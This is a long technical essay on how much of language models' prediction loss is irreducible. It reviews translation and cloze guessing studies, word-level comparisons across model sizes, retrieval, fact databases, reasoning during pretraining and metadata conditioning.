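Ghazvininejad and Knight (2016), in *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game*, collected more guesses and analysed them more carefully. They got an upper bound of 0.48 bits per character and a lower bound of 0.21. When a machine played the same game, their method overestimated its known compression rate by about 13%, so their best guess for the translations is 0.42 bits per character. This is 34% of the 1.25 bits per character they found for English without the source text.

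At 0.42 bits per character, a 55-character sentence has as much uncertainty as a choice among roughly 9 million equally likely translations. That number seems more plausible given the eleven human translations of one Chinese sentence that Zoph and colleagues print. All eleven mean that at least 12 people died in last week's fighting (one is "Last week's fight took at least 12 lives"), but no two have the same wording.

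Translation is an imperfect measure of wording. Translators tend to follow the order and emphasis of the original, while a writer with only a message in mind is freer, so the true wording term may be larger. It could also be smaller, because some of what translators add is fact. Ghazvininejad and Knight point out that translating "uncle" into Persian requires knowing whether he is on the mother's or the father's side.

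The figure of 34% also doesn't carry over to current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a total loss of 0.48 bits per byte on web pages, which is as much as the upper bound for the translations alone. If 0.42 bits were wording, wording would make up almost nine tenths of the loss. The real share is probably lower, because a model that good should also predict translators' wording better than the volunteers did. But wording makes up a larger share of the remaining loss when a predictor improves faster at messages than at wording.

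Word choices that seem free because a weak predictor can't predict them can still be learnable. Even with the Spanish available, the compressor used about twice as many bits as the bilingual guessers, so about half of its loss on the translations was reducible.

People's texts differ much more when they also choose what to say. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan et al., 2023) compared what different people wrote in response to the same input. Translations and simplifications of a given sentence were fairly similar. Replies to a given conversation often had no words in common, although some had similar meanings. The paper doesn't measure these differences in bits, and the replies may be more varied than they would normally be, because each person wrote several and could deliberately make them different.

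### How much people differ on the next word

Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, asked 470 people to guess the words of 55 short passages of news, popular science and fiction. Participants saw the beginning of a passage, typed the word they expected next, then saw the real word and guessed the next one. About 40 people guessed each word. Only 5% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, were highly predictable, and for most words the most common guess was wrong. The part of speech and the general meaning were often predictable even when the word wasn't.

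This kind of disagreement mixes message and wording, as one of the 3,085 unfinished sentences in Peelle, Miller and colleagues' *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (2020) shows. At least 100 people completed each sentence with the first word that came to mind. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee", 8% "nest" and 6% "wasp", and the rest gave rarer answers such as "beehive" and "stinger". The entropy of the answers is 2.66 bits. How much of it is wording depends on which answers count as the same message:

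| Answers that count as the same message | Message (bits) | Wording (bits) | Share of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| hive = beehive | 2.5 | 0.2 | 7% |
| hive = beehive = nest; sting = stinger | 2.1 | 0.6 | 22% |
| The same, and bee = wasp = hornet = yellowjacket | 1.8 | 0.9 | 33% |

None of these groupings is clearly the right one. The difference between a bee and a wasp matters to a beekeeper, but it hardly matters to someone who just wants to say that the man is afraid of being stung. The size of the wording term therefore depends on which definition of the message the formula uses.

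The same data allow a rough estimate of the slips term. Peelle and colleagues corrected about 1% of the answers by hand, for misspellings and typing errors but also for differences such as singular and plural. If one word in a hundred contains a slip, and there are a hundred equally likely slips for each word, slips add about 0.15 bits per word, or 0.03 bits per byte. That would be about 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on web pages. The real figure is probably lower, because people are likely to check a web page more carefully than an answer in a paid survey, and some slips are habits that a model can detect from the context.

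Guessing games miss much of the uncertainty that matters for prediction loss. With 40 guesses per word, the smallest share a guessed word can have is 1/40, a surprisal of 5.3 bits. Rarer words get no probability at all, as *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities* also notes. The review *Prediction in reading* adds that participants have time to reflect, and that some give overly simple or unnatural answers.

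Several teams have compared these guesses with the predictions of language models. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used Luke and Christianson's passages and measured the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Two halves of the human crowd were 0.42 apart, partly because each half contained only about 20 people. GPT-2 was 0.64 from the crowd, and BLOOM, which is more than a thousand times larger, was 0.61. GPT-2 did worst where people disagreed most.

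*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) finds a similar mismatch in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, tested on the sentences from Peelle and colleagues. The larger models ranked the human answers more accurately. But when three quarters of people gave the same word, the largest model assigned that word a probability of only about 25% on average.

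Not all of this gap should be counted as reducible loss. People in these studies write down the first word that occurs to them, while a model learns to predict what authors write, and authors often avoid the obvious word. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) supports this with an experiment on GPT-2. Further training on the passages themselves left the model's predictions about as far from the crowd's guesses as before (0.61), whereas training on the guesses reduced the distance to 0.55. The model seems to learn something from the guesses that it doesn't learn from ordinary text, although the training set was tiny.

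### An entropy rate from a tree of meaning

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) calculates an entropy from the way a text divides into parts. A language model cuts a story into at most K coherent chunks, then cuts each chunk in the same way until mostly single tokens are left. This produces a tree with the whole story at the top and its tokens at the bottom.

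The calculation itself uses random trees. A chunk of n tokens splits into K parts, some of which may be empty, and all the possible splits are equally likely. There are

Z_K(n) = (n + K − 1)! / [n! (K − 1)!]

of them, so the probability of a whole tree is the product of 1/Z_K(n) over all the chunks that the procedure tries to split. With K = 2, for example, three tokens can split as 3+0, 2+1, 1+2 or 0+3. If one part gets all three tokens, the splitting ends there. Otherwise the part with two tokens splits again in one of three ways. The entropy is ln 4 + ½ ln 3, or about 1.94 nats.

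For long texts, the entropy grows in proportion to the length, at about 2.5 nats per token when K = 4. Zhong and colleagues picked this K for Reddit stories because it best matched the chunk sizes in the real trees. On 925 of these stories, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 has a nearly equal loss of 2.56 nats per token.

In all four collections, the entropy of the random trees was close to the model's loss. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people, and 6 for modern poetry. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical organization of meaning is a major component of the uncertainty of language, but not all of it, since their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world.

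The agreement is too close to support that interpretation. The tree is derived from the text, so by the chain rule the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. If the tree accounted for 2.5 of at most 2.56 nats, knowing all the chunk sizes would be enough to predict nearly every word of the story, but the sizes don't even reveal what the story is about.

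Real trees are probably much more predictable than random ones. The random model treats every way of splitting a phrase as equally likely, but a reader who knows grammar would expect some splits far more than others. Matching the overall distribution of chunk sizes doesn't test for this, and Zhong and colleagues found that real trees keep many more clauses intact than random splitting does. The figure of 2.5 nats is better understood as a rough upper limit on the entropy of the trees, which could be far lower. The figure rises and falls with the model's loss across four kinds of text, but this may only mean that harder texts score higher on both measures.

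This result leaves almost nothing for wording, while the translation studies attribute about a third of the total to it. The two estimates don't conflict, because part of the tree's entropy is wording. For example, "at least 12 people were killed" and "at least 12 died" have the same message but different numbers of tokens, so they have different trees. Because the estimates overlap, they can't be added to get a total.

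The guessing studies don't contradict either of them, because those studies measure message and wording together. None of the three approaches separates facts from beliefs. The Spanish original of a speech gives a predictor the whole message, including anything the speaker got wrong. Measuring I(M;F|C) would require giving the predictor the facts without the speaker's account of them.

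## Which words larger models predict better

One can also run a small and a large model over the same text and compare their surprisal word by word, which is simpler than supplying the facts. This shows which words the larger model predicts better, although it doesn't show what that model has learned.

### Names, nouns and rare words

Much of the early evidence comes from research on reading. People slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists use a language model's surprisal at each word to predict how long readers spend on it. Among earlier models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Researchers then noticed that the largest models, which predict text best, predict reading times worse than smaller ones do.

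In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) looked for the words responsible for the poorer fit to reading times. They tested 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories and ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

The problem was worst on names, other nouns and adjectives, where larger models had low surprisal but people still slowed down. On the nouns and adjectives, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, a bigger gap than for the text as a whole. On modal verbs such as "can" and "must", the gap was less than 1 bit. Oh and Schuler chose these groups because the models fitted reading times badly there, so their results aren't a full breakdown of the gains.

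In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced the pattern to word frequency. They added a fourth model family, Pythia, and two more collections of reading times, and sorted the words in each collection into five equal groups by how common they are in general. The gap in surprisal between small and large models was widest for the rarest fifth and much narrower for common words.

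Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in its training, so Oh and colleagues could also see when this gap opens. During the first 500 million tokens, models of every size mainly learned to predict the most common words. They then began learning rarer ones, but size made little difference until about 2 billion tokens. From about 4 billion tokens onward, the small models slowed down while the large ones kept improving. At the end of training, after 300 billion tokens, the gap was larger for rarer words.

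Oh and colleagues studied how larger models predict rare words by limiting each model's input to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before the word. Every model's predictions got worse, and those of the larger models got worse by the most, so part of their advantage comes from text further back. Larger models also make better use of the last few words.

Leaked test passages don't explain why larger models predict reading times worse. A larger model might have memorized the test texts, which include Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, a novel freely available online. But *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Oh and others in which larger models trained on carefully filtered text still predicted reading times worse.

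But the effect depends on the text. Zhu and colleagues trained five models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of Chinese web pages. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on a word, using the difference in log-likelihood. On a detective novel, the improvement grew from 1,216 for the smallest model to 2,642 for the largest. On encyclopedia-style passages, it shrank from 100 to 28, and on news reports it was greatest for a medium-sized model.

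This makes the reading-time evidence a weaker guide to what larger models have learned, because a poor fit to readers in one collection may reflect the collection as much as the model. The direct comparisons of surprisal don't have this problem, but they use English text, and Zhu and colleagues' main analysis doesn't break down the loss by type of word.

### What a well-predicted name shows

It is tempting to conclude that larger models predict rare names better because they know more facts. But suppose the surprisal on "Keynes" in a newspaper column falls from 9 bits with a small model to 5 bits with a large one. There are several possible reasons:

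- **Knowledge.** The sentence says who wrote *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, and only the large model knows.
- **Memorized text.** The sentence is a stock phrase that appears on thousands of web pages, and the large model can complete it word for word.
- **Topic.** The column is about government deficits, and the large model has learned that Keynes often comes up in such columns.
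- **The author's habits.** The columnist has already quoted Keynes twice, and the large model has picked up the preference.

Each of these would reduce the loss by the same 4 bits. Knowing who wrote the book is world modelling, and recognizing the columnist's preference is author modelling. Using the topic involves both, because it requires knowing what the column is about and whom people like to quote.

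Some evidence supports the explanations that don't involve facts. Oh and Schuler cite work showing that larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more of their training text verbatim. The 2025 follow-up rules out leaked test passages, but a model could still have memorized a common phrase from other text. Larger models also rely more on distant text, which is consistent with the explanations based on topic and habit.

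Many names also consist of several tokens, and the later ones are often easy to predict. Oh and Schuler give the example of "Presley" after "Elvis". A model can learn this pairing without learning anything else about the singer.

Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, found a similar effect within single words. Flattening the probabilities of four GPT-2 models, which makes the models less certain, improved the fit to reading times by 14% to 89%. The improvement came mainly from words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, perhaps because GPT-2 is more certain than human readers of how a word will continue once it has begun. But flattening usually adds some surprisal at each easily predicted token, so it may also improve the fit simply by making words with several tokens more surprising.

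So lower surprisal on names isn't by itself evidence that a model has learned more about the world. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the model the fact or the author's identity.

### Common words make up most of the total

Even if predictions of rare words improve the most, they may contribute little to the average, because rare words make up little of the text. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) measured the loss of three Pythia models and calculated how much of it came from the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of ordinary English text. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Kim's figures.

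| Pythia model | Average loss (nats) | Share from common words | Loss from common words | Loss from other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 4.32 | 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | about 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | about 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |

The loss falls by 0.25 nats between the 1-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Common words account for about 0.18 nats of that drop, or about 70%. The shares are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 60% to 80%.

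Between the two smaller models, by contrast, more than 80% of the gain comes from the other words. That comparison is less reliable, since Kim may have used the standard release of the 160-million model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left that release out of their ensembles because its loss was too far above that of other training runs of the same size. If Kim did use it, much of the apparent gain comes from a bad run rather than the difference in size.

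Common words supply about 70% of the total gain from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, which supports Kim's conclusion that larger models mainly improve on common words. Kim's claim that they effectively ignore rare words goes too far. The other words supply about 30% of the gain but make up only about a quarter of the text, so the gain is roughly 0.3 nats for each of them and 0.23 for each common word. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' finding that rare words improve more, although the rounding makes the difference uncertain.

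A word's frequency is also a poor guide to whether predicting it requires factual knowledge. "East" is a common word, but in a sentence about which way a river flows, predicting it requires knowing the geography. "Dilapidated" is much rarer, but a writer may choose it over "run-down" purely as a matter of style. So the 70% figure doesn't show that most of the gain comes from grammar or style.

### Labelling uncertainty with a larger model

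A more direct approach is to take each token where a small model's prediction is uncertain and check whether a larger model's prediction is confident. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Sweden's largest lake. The phrase "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so any uncertainty about it is due to a lack of knowledge. But many continuations are equally natural after "Vänern is", and no amount of knowledge would settle which one the author chose.

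One study ran two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. When the small model was uncertain about the next token, the study labelled that uncertainty knowable if the large model was almost certain, and unknowable if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. In a similar comparison with a 30-billion-parameter model, the tokens that only the larger model was sure of were often dates, people's names and technical terms.

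Next, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. Given one knowable and one unknowable token, the probe ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. They compared tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain, so its overall uncertainty doesn't explain this result. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, so that the probe couldn't rely on learning, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop. A probe trained on Wikipedia still ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on code.

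They also tried a method that needs no labels. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its own guesses, then the same prompt again. They expected that a model that lacks a fact would tend to repeat the guess the second time, as if it had just learned the answer, while a model that faces a free choice would still predict other continuations as well. The method predicted the labels better than chance.

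The small model therefore seems to represent, to some extent, whether it is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in several ways. But the experiment doesn't show how common each case is, because Ahdritz and colleagues used equal numbers of both and left out the tokens in between.

The labels also contain errors. If neither model can predict the year a village church burned down, the method labels the year unknowable, even though a better model might predict it. The method also measures only the large model's certainty, not its accuracy. If the large model has memorized a passage, the method will label the writer's free choices in it knowable, so the articles had to be new.

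Most importantly, the labels describe only the gain from the small model to the large one. The method labels all of the 65-billion-parameter model's remaining uncertainty as unknowable, so it can't measure how much of that model's own loss a better model could remove.

### Measuring the gap with ensembles

In 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a probe of this type with two other ways to estimate how much a model has left to learn at each token. The simplest is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. The other is the disagreement within an ensemble of two or three similar models. They judged all three estimates against the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a larger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B.

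The table shows how well each method predicted this divergence for the largest model tested in each family. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Model family | Ensemble disagreement | Model's own uncertainty | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
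| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

These results are much less favourable to the probe than the original ones, but they don't contradict them. Ahdritz and colleagues' best-known result is about telling apart two clear-cut groups, while here the probe had to predict an exact amount. It also had only 1,152 tokens to learn from. A probe may well pick out clear cases of missing knowledge and still be a poor measure of how much knowledge is missing. Ensembles do better at measuring the amount, although developers have to train several models to get one. (For small models that predict one character at a time, the model's own uncertainty worked better than disagreement.)

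The comparison still relies on a larger model as the reference. If neither that model nor the smaller models have learned a fact, none of the three methods will count it as something left to learn.

When models that differ only in their random seed disagree, some of the loss must be reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used such disagreement to study easy and hard tokens. They sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain another model, OLMo-7B, was about them. Then they measured how much Pythia models of the same size disagreed, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

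Disagreement shrank in every group as models got larger, but it shrank fastest on the easiest tokens and slowest on the hardest. Hard tokens therefore make up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Adding a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models gave a similar trend, although these were trained slightly differently.

The models' disagreement on hard tokens shows that some of the loss on them is avoidable, even though one would expect the most free choice and chance there. But it doesn't show what the models get wrong, because a misjudged fact and a misjudged preference between synonyms would both cause disagreement.

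Hard tokens can still contribute substantially to the next gain even if disagreement on them declines slowly. Suppose models disagree by 0.10 nats on hard tokens and 0.01 nats on easy ones. If a larger model reduces the disagreement by 20% on hard tokens and 50% on easy ones, the reduction per token is still four times as large on hard tokens (0.02 nats versus 0.005).

### What average loss can hide

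All of these studies break down the loss by the kind of token. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, break it down by where the correct token ranks among the model's predictions. If four other tokens have a higher probability than the correct one, its rank error e is 4. Let pₑ be the share of tokens with rank error e, and let Qₑ be the average probability that the model gave to the correct token in those cases (the geometric mean). C is the sum of all the Qₑ, and qₑ is Qₑ/C. Then

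prediction loss = −Σ pₑ log pₑ + Σ pₑ log(pₑ/qₑ) − log C

The first term, the error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which for a good model is first. The second, self-alignment, measures how far the model's probabilities at each rank differ from how often the correct token has that rank. The third depends on what Yan and colleagues call confidence, which grows as the model assigns higher probabilities to correct tokens at each rank.

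Yan and colleagues calculated the three terms for 32 models that span five orders of magnitude in size. Only error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. Across all the models, a power law fitted error-entropy slightly better than it fitted the whole loss, with an R² of 0.90 against 0.87 on C4 and 0.86 against 0.84 on Wikipedia. Within some model families, it fitted the whole loss better. Error-entropy makes up 80% to 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues think this smaller share is why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts.

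A simpler explanation is that their power laws, like those of Kaplan and colleagues, have no floor, so they must eventually overestimate progress. The error-entropy is the quantity that Shannon calculated from his volunteers' guesses, but with a model making the guesses, so it can't fall below the entropy of the text. Its power law must therefore also break down at some point.

The error-entropy also differs from the reducible part of the loss, because it can include loss that no model could remove. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model assigns heads a probability of 60%. The correct outcome ranks first in the model's predictions 60% of the time and second 40% of the time, so the error-entropy is 0.97 bits. That is the model's entire loss, and no other model could do better.

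The breakdown does show that the average loss combines different kinds of improvement. A model can get better at ranking tokens while its average loss hardly moves, if its probabilities get worse in other ways. The average can also hide worse predictions of rare words. Kim trained models with 85 million parameters that differed mainly in vocabulary size. Increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens reduced the average loss from 3.18 to 3.14 nats, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4.

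The probabilities a model gives to individual tokens can help forecast its later performance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tests later in its training, using its early test results and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula based on average loss.

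That comparison changes both the method and the data, so a fairer one is with a similar network given only average probabilities. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, that network's predictions were off by 1.8 points, while those of the network given individual token probabilities were off by 0.5. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ in ways that affect what they can do.

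### How far these models are from the best

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far weaker than today's best. The results on easy and hard tokens come mainly from models with at most 410 million parameters, and the Chinese models have at most 1.4 billion. The largest models in the word-by-word comparisons, OPT-66B and LLaMA-65B, date from 2022 and 2023.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured loss on web pages from August 2026. Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, has a loss of about 0.49 nats per byte, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 0.334. Pythia-12B has about ten times as much reducible loss as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base under the researchers' central estimate of the floor, and about three times as much under their lowest estimate.

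It is risky to extrapolate from the LLaMA models to a much stronger model, because the kinds of words that improve change as models learn. Small models improve first on common words and later on rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base may already predict most of the names and dates that LLaMA-65B predicted better than LLaMA-7B. Its next gains could come from still rarer facts, or from predicting more precisely what a particular writer will say.

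## What happens to the loss when a model is given facts, time to reason or the author's identity

When a small model loses 9 bits on the name "Keynes" in a newspaper column, a researcher can put a page about *The General Theory* in front of the column, run the same model again and see how far the surprisal falls. More generally, the test keeps the model and the target text fixed, adds some extra information z to the context x, and measures the average saving on the tokens y of the target text:

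saving = average of [log q(y | x, z) − log q(y | x)]

For a perfect predictor, this is how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about the text. A real model's loss may fall by less if the model can't use the extra page, or by more if the page leads it to apply something it had learned but failed to apply before.

Suppose the page about the book saves 5 bits on "Keynes", but an equally long page about another part of economics saves 3. Then the fact accounts for only 2 of the 5 bits, and the rest comes from the subject or from having more text. Similarly, the columnist's earlier columns should be compared with someone else's columns on the same subject. The extra text also mustn't contain passages from the target text, because the model could copy them. The savings should be broken down by type of token too, because a page of facts that saves as much on adjectives as on names and dates is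 supplying more than facts. Most experiments so far have had only one or two of these controls.

How to interpret a drop in loss also depends on what the model is given. Time to reason and public facts can reduce only the reducible loss, because a perfect predictor would do just as well without them. A person's private messages can also reduce the entropy of the text.

Most of these experiments report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The reduction in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities, so a fall from 20 to 18 lowers the loss by 0.11 nats per token and a fall from 10 to 8 lowers it by 0.22.

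### Passages from a searchable store

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a finished model a searchable copy of its own training text. For every position in that text, the store holds the model's internal representation of the context, together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, their method (kNN-LM) finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and turns the words that followed them into probabilities, with closer matches counting for more. It then mixes these with the model's own probabilities:

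p(w) = λ · p_store(w) + (1 − λ) · p_model(w)

Suppose λ is 1/4, the model gives the right name a probability of 1%, and the store gives it 80%. The mixture gives it 21%, and the surprisal falls from 6.6 bits to 2.3. But if the store gives the right word no probability at all, the surprisal is 0.4 bits higher than with the model alone. The store therefore has to reduce surprisal a lot on some words to make up for the increase on others.

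On Wikipedia articles the method lowered perplexity by 2.9 points, and it seemed to help most with rare patterns such as facts. (RETRO, a DeepMind model from 2021, built the retrieval of passages into training.)

Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, examined where the gain comes from. In their basic version, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 18.65 to 16.12, which lowers the loss by 0.146 nats per word. This gain shrank to 0.033 nats when they removed from the store every stretch of eight or more words that also occurs in the test articles, along with a window of about 200 words around it. On a collection of books, which share much less text with each other, the same filter reduced the gain only from 0.148 to 0.125 nats.

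So most of the gain on Wikipedia depended on passages that overlap with the test articles. But the filter may remove too much, because two articles that state the same fact often use the same words, and the filter also deletes any other facts nearby.

The store also helped with every part of speech. It helped most with adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, names and verbs, which the model had predicted worst. On adjectives it lowered perplexity by 16%, or about 0.18 nats per word. Many adjectives are a matter of taste or style rather than fact, so the retrieved passages probably helped with wording too. The breakdown includes the overlapping passages, which reveal both wording and facts.

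The store contained only material the model had already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) concludes that the ordinary model under-fits some tokens, meaning that it hasn't learned them as well as the training text would allow. As a check, a copy of the model was trained until it fitted the training text almost perfectly, and its predictions were then mixed with the original's. The copy seemed to have memorized some rare contexts that could help in predicting new text. The savings from the store are therefore a sign of reducible loss, and they don't measure how much a model would gain from facts missing from its training text.

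### Facts from a database

Retrieved passages contain much more than facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to supply the facts alone. They used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then stored them as 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value (Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio).

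They then trained small models, with up to 382 million parameters, on the marked text. When a fact is coming up, the model writes a query, the database returns the value, and the model continues the sentence. The returned values don't count towards the training loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorize them.

On new Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 1.98 points lower on average than for ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. A drop of that size lowers the loss by about 0.10 nats per token if the ordinary model's perplexity is 20, and by about 0.22 if it is 10.

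Part of the reduction in loss could come from the queries themselves. A query for Napoleon's birthplace reveals that the sentence is about to name it, which is information about the message rather than the world. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated perplexity in three ways, one of which includes the model's loss on its own queries. Perplexity was lower by all three measures, so this information can't explain the whole reduction.

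The comparison still changes two things at once. A model with a database can look facts up, and it also has more capacity for everything else because it doesn't need to store those facts. If lookup alone reduced the loss, most of the reduction should be on names, dates and places, but average perplexity doesn't show which words became easier to predict.

With the database, the 382-million-parameter model's score for factual accuracy in biographies rose from 14.0 to 31.9, close to the 34.0 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Models with and without a database did about equally well on five tests of general language understanding.

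### Time to reason

A model can have all the relevant facts and still predict badly, because it does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. For example, the answer to a calculation may follow from the numbers above it but take several steps to work out. A model that writes out its reasoning before it predicts can do more computation. Quiet-STaR, a method from 2024, trained a model to do this on ordinary text by rewarding reasoning that made the following text more probable.

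*RLP* (2025) uses a reward that is almost the same as the saving defined above. It is the log-probability the model gives the real next token after some reasoning, minus the log-probability from a slowly updated copy of the same model that doesn't reason. Reasoning that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 gets a reward of 2 bits.

The average reward can understate how much reasoning could reduce the loss. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to a probability of 0.9 for the right token and another leads to 0.1. Their surprisals average 1.74 bits. But a model that averaged the two probabilities would give the token a probability of 0.5, which is a surprisal of 1 bit.

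In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward, which is 1 if the model's guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that a smaller model predicted easily. The table shows how often the model's top guess was right on new problems. It groups tokens by the original model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its prediction.

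| Method | Entropy above 0.5 ("easy") | Above 1.0 ("medium") | Above 1.5 ("hard") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The gains are 3.5, 4.1 and 3.3 percentage points. Hard tokens benefit more only in relative terms, with accuracy rising by 16%, compared with 8% on easy tokens. But the "easy" group includes all the medium and hard tokens and leaves out the tokens that the model was nearly sure of. A comparison with truly easy tokens would probably show a bigger contrast, because accuracy on them has little room to improve.

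The middle row shows that reasoning can also make predictions much worse. The original model had learned to reason in order to solve problems, and when it reasoned before guessing the next token, it was nearly always wrong. Extra computation helps only if the model has learned to use it to predict the next token.

Even the trained model's gains may not all come from reasoning, because it was also trained on competition mathematics and the accuracy comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same problems in the ordinary way. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also reports that the method doesn't substantially outperform its base model, although a newer method in the same paper does better.

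We also can't infer from accuracy how much the loss fell. A model that put all its probability on one guess and was right 45% of the time would have an infinite loss, because it would give the real token a probability of zero whenever it was wrong.

In one example from Dong and colleagues, the model has to continue a lesson on calculating the length of a vector after the words "go over some". It reasons that the lesson has already introduced the formulas, and that educational texts often go on to "steps" or "examples". This reasoning is about what the writer plans to do and involves hardly any mathematics. Reasoning can therefore reduce the loss through author modelling as well as world modelling, even on mathematical text.

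### A label for the source

Telling a model where a text appeared is one simple way to give it information about the writer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each training document. They left the names out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them.

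A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. But its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary model trained on the same 160 billion tokens. This doesn't show that the labels are useless for prediction, because the model had just spent the last part of its training learning to predict without them.

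Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, ran a better test of what a label is worth. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same news articles. One model saw each article's web address, country and continent first, and the other saw only the article. Then they tested both models with and without the labels, counting only the loss on the articles themselves. These are the perplexities:

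| | Labels shown in the test | Labels withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Trained without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The fairest comparison tests each model under the conditions it was trained for. Perplexity is then 9.33 for the model trained with labels and 9.97 for the one trained without them, so the labels reduce the loss by 0.066 nats per token, or 2.9%. Withholding the labels from the model trained with them raises its loss by 0.113 nats per token, but about two fifths of that increase arises because the model has come to depend on them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in artificial languages, where training with labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short context.

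Labels reduced the loss of the model that had never seen them by only 0.012 nats, less than a fifth of 0.066. Measuring the value of information by adding it to an off-the-shelf model can therefore greatly underestimate that value. The test described at the start has this problem because it keeps the model fixed. Training a separate model for each condition solves the problem but introduces random differences between training runs, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model per condition.

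The web address accounts for most of the benefit, and adding the country or continent changes little. But a web address can contain words from the headline as well as the site's name. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that full web addresses made the training loss fall faster, while labels for quality, topic and format did not. Empty labels also had no effect, and adding the other labels to the address brought no further improvement, so the label's length doesn't explain the faster fall. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed it to copying, because the end of an address often summarizes the page and contains some of its words.

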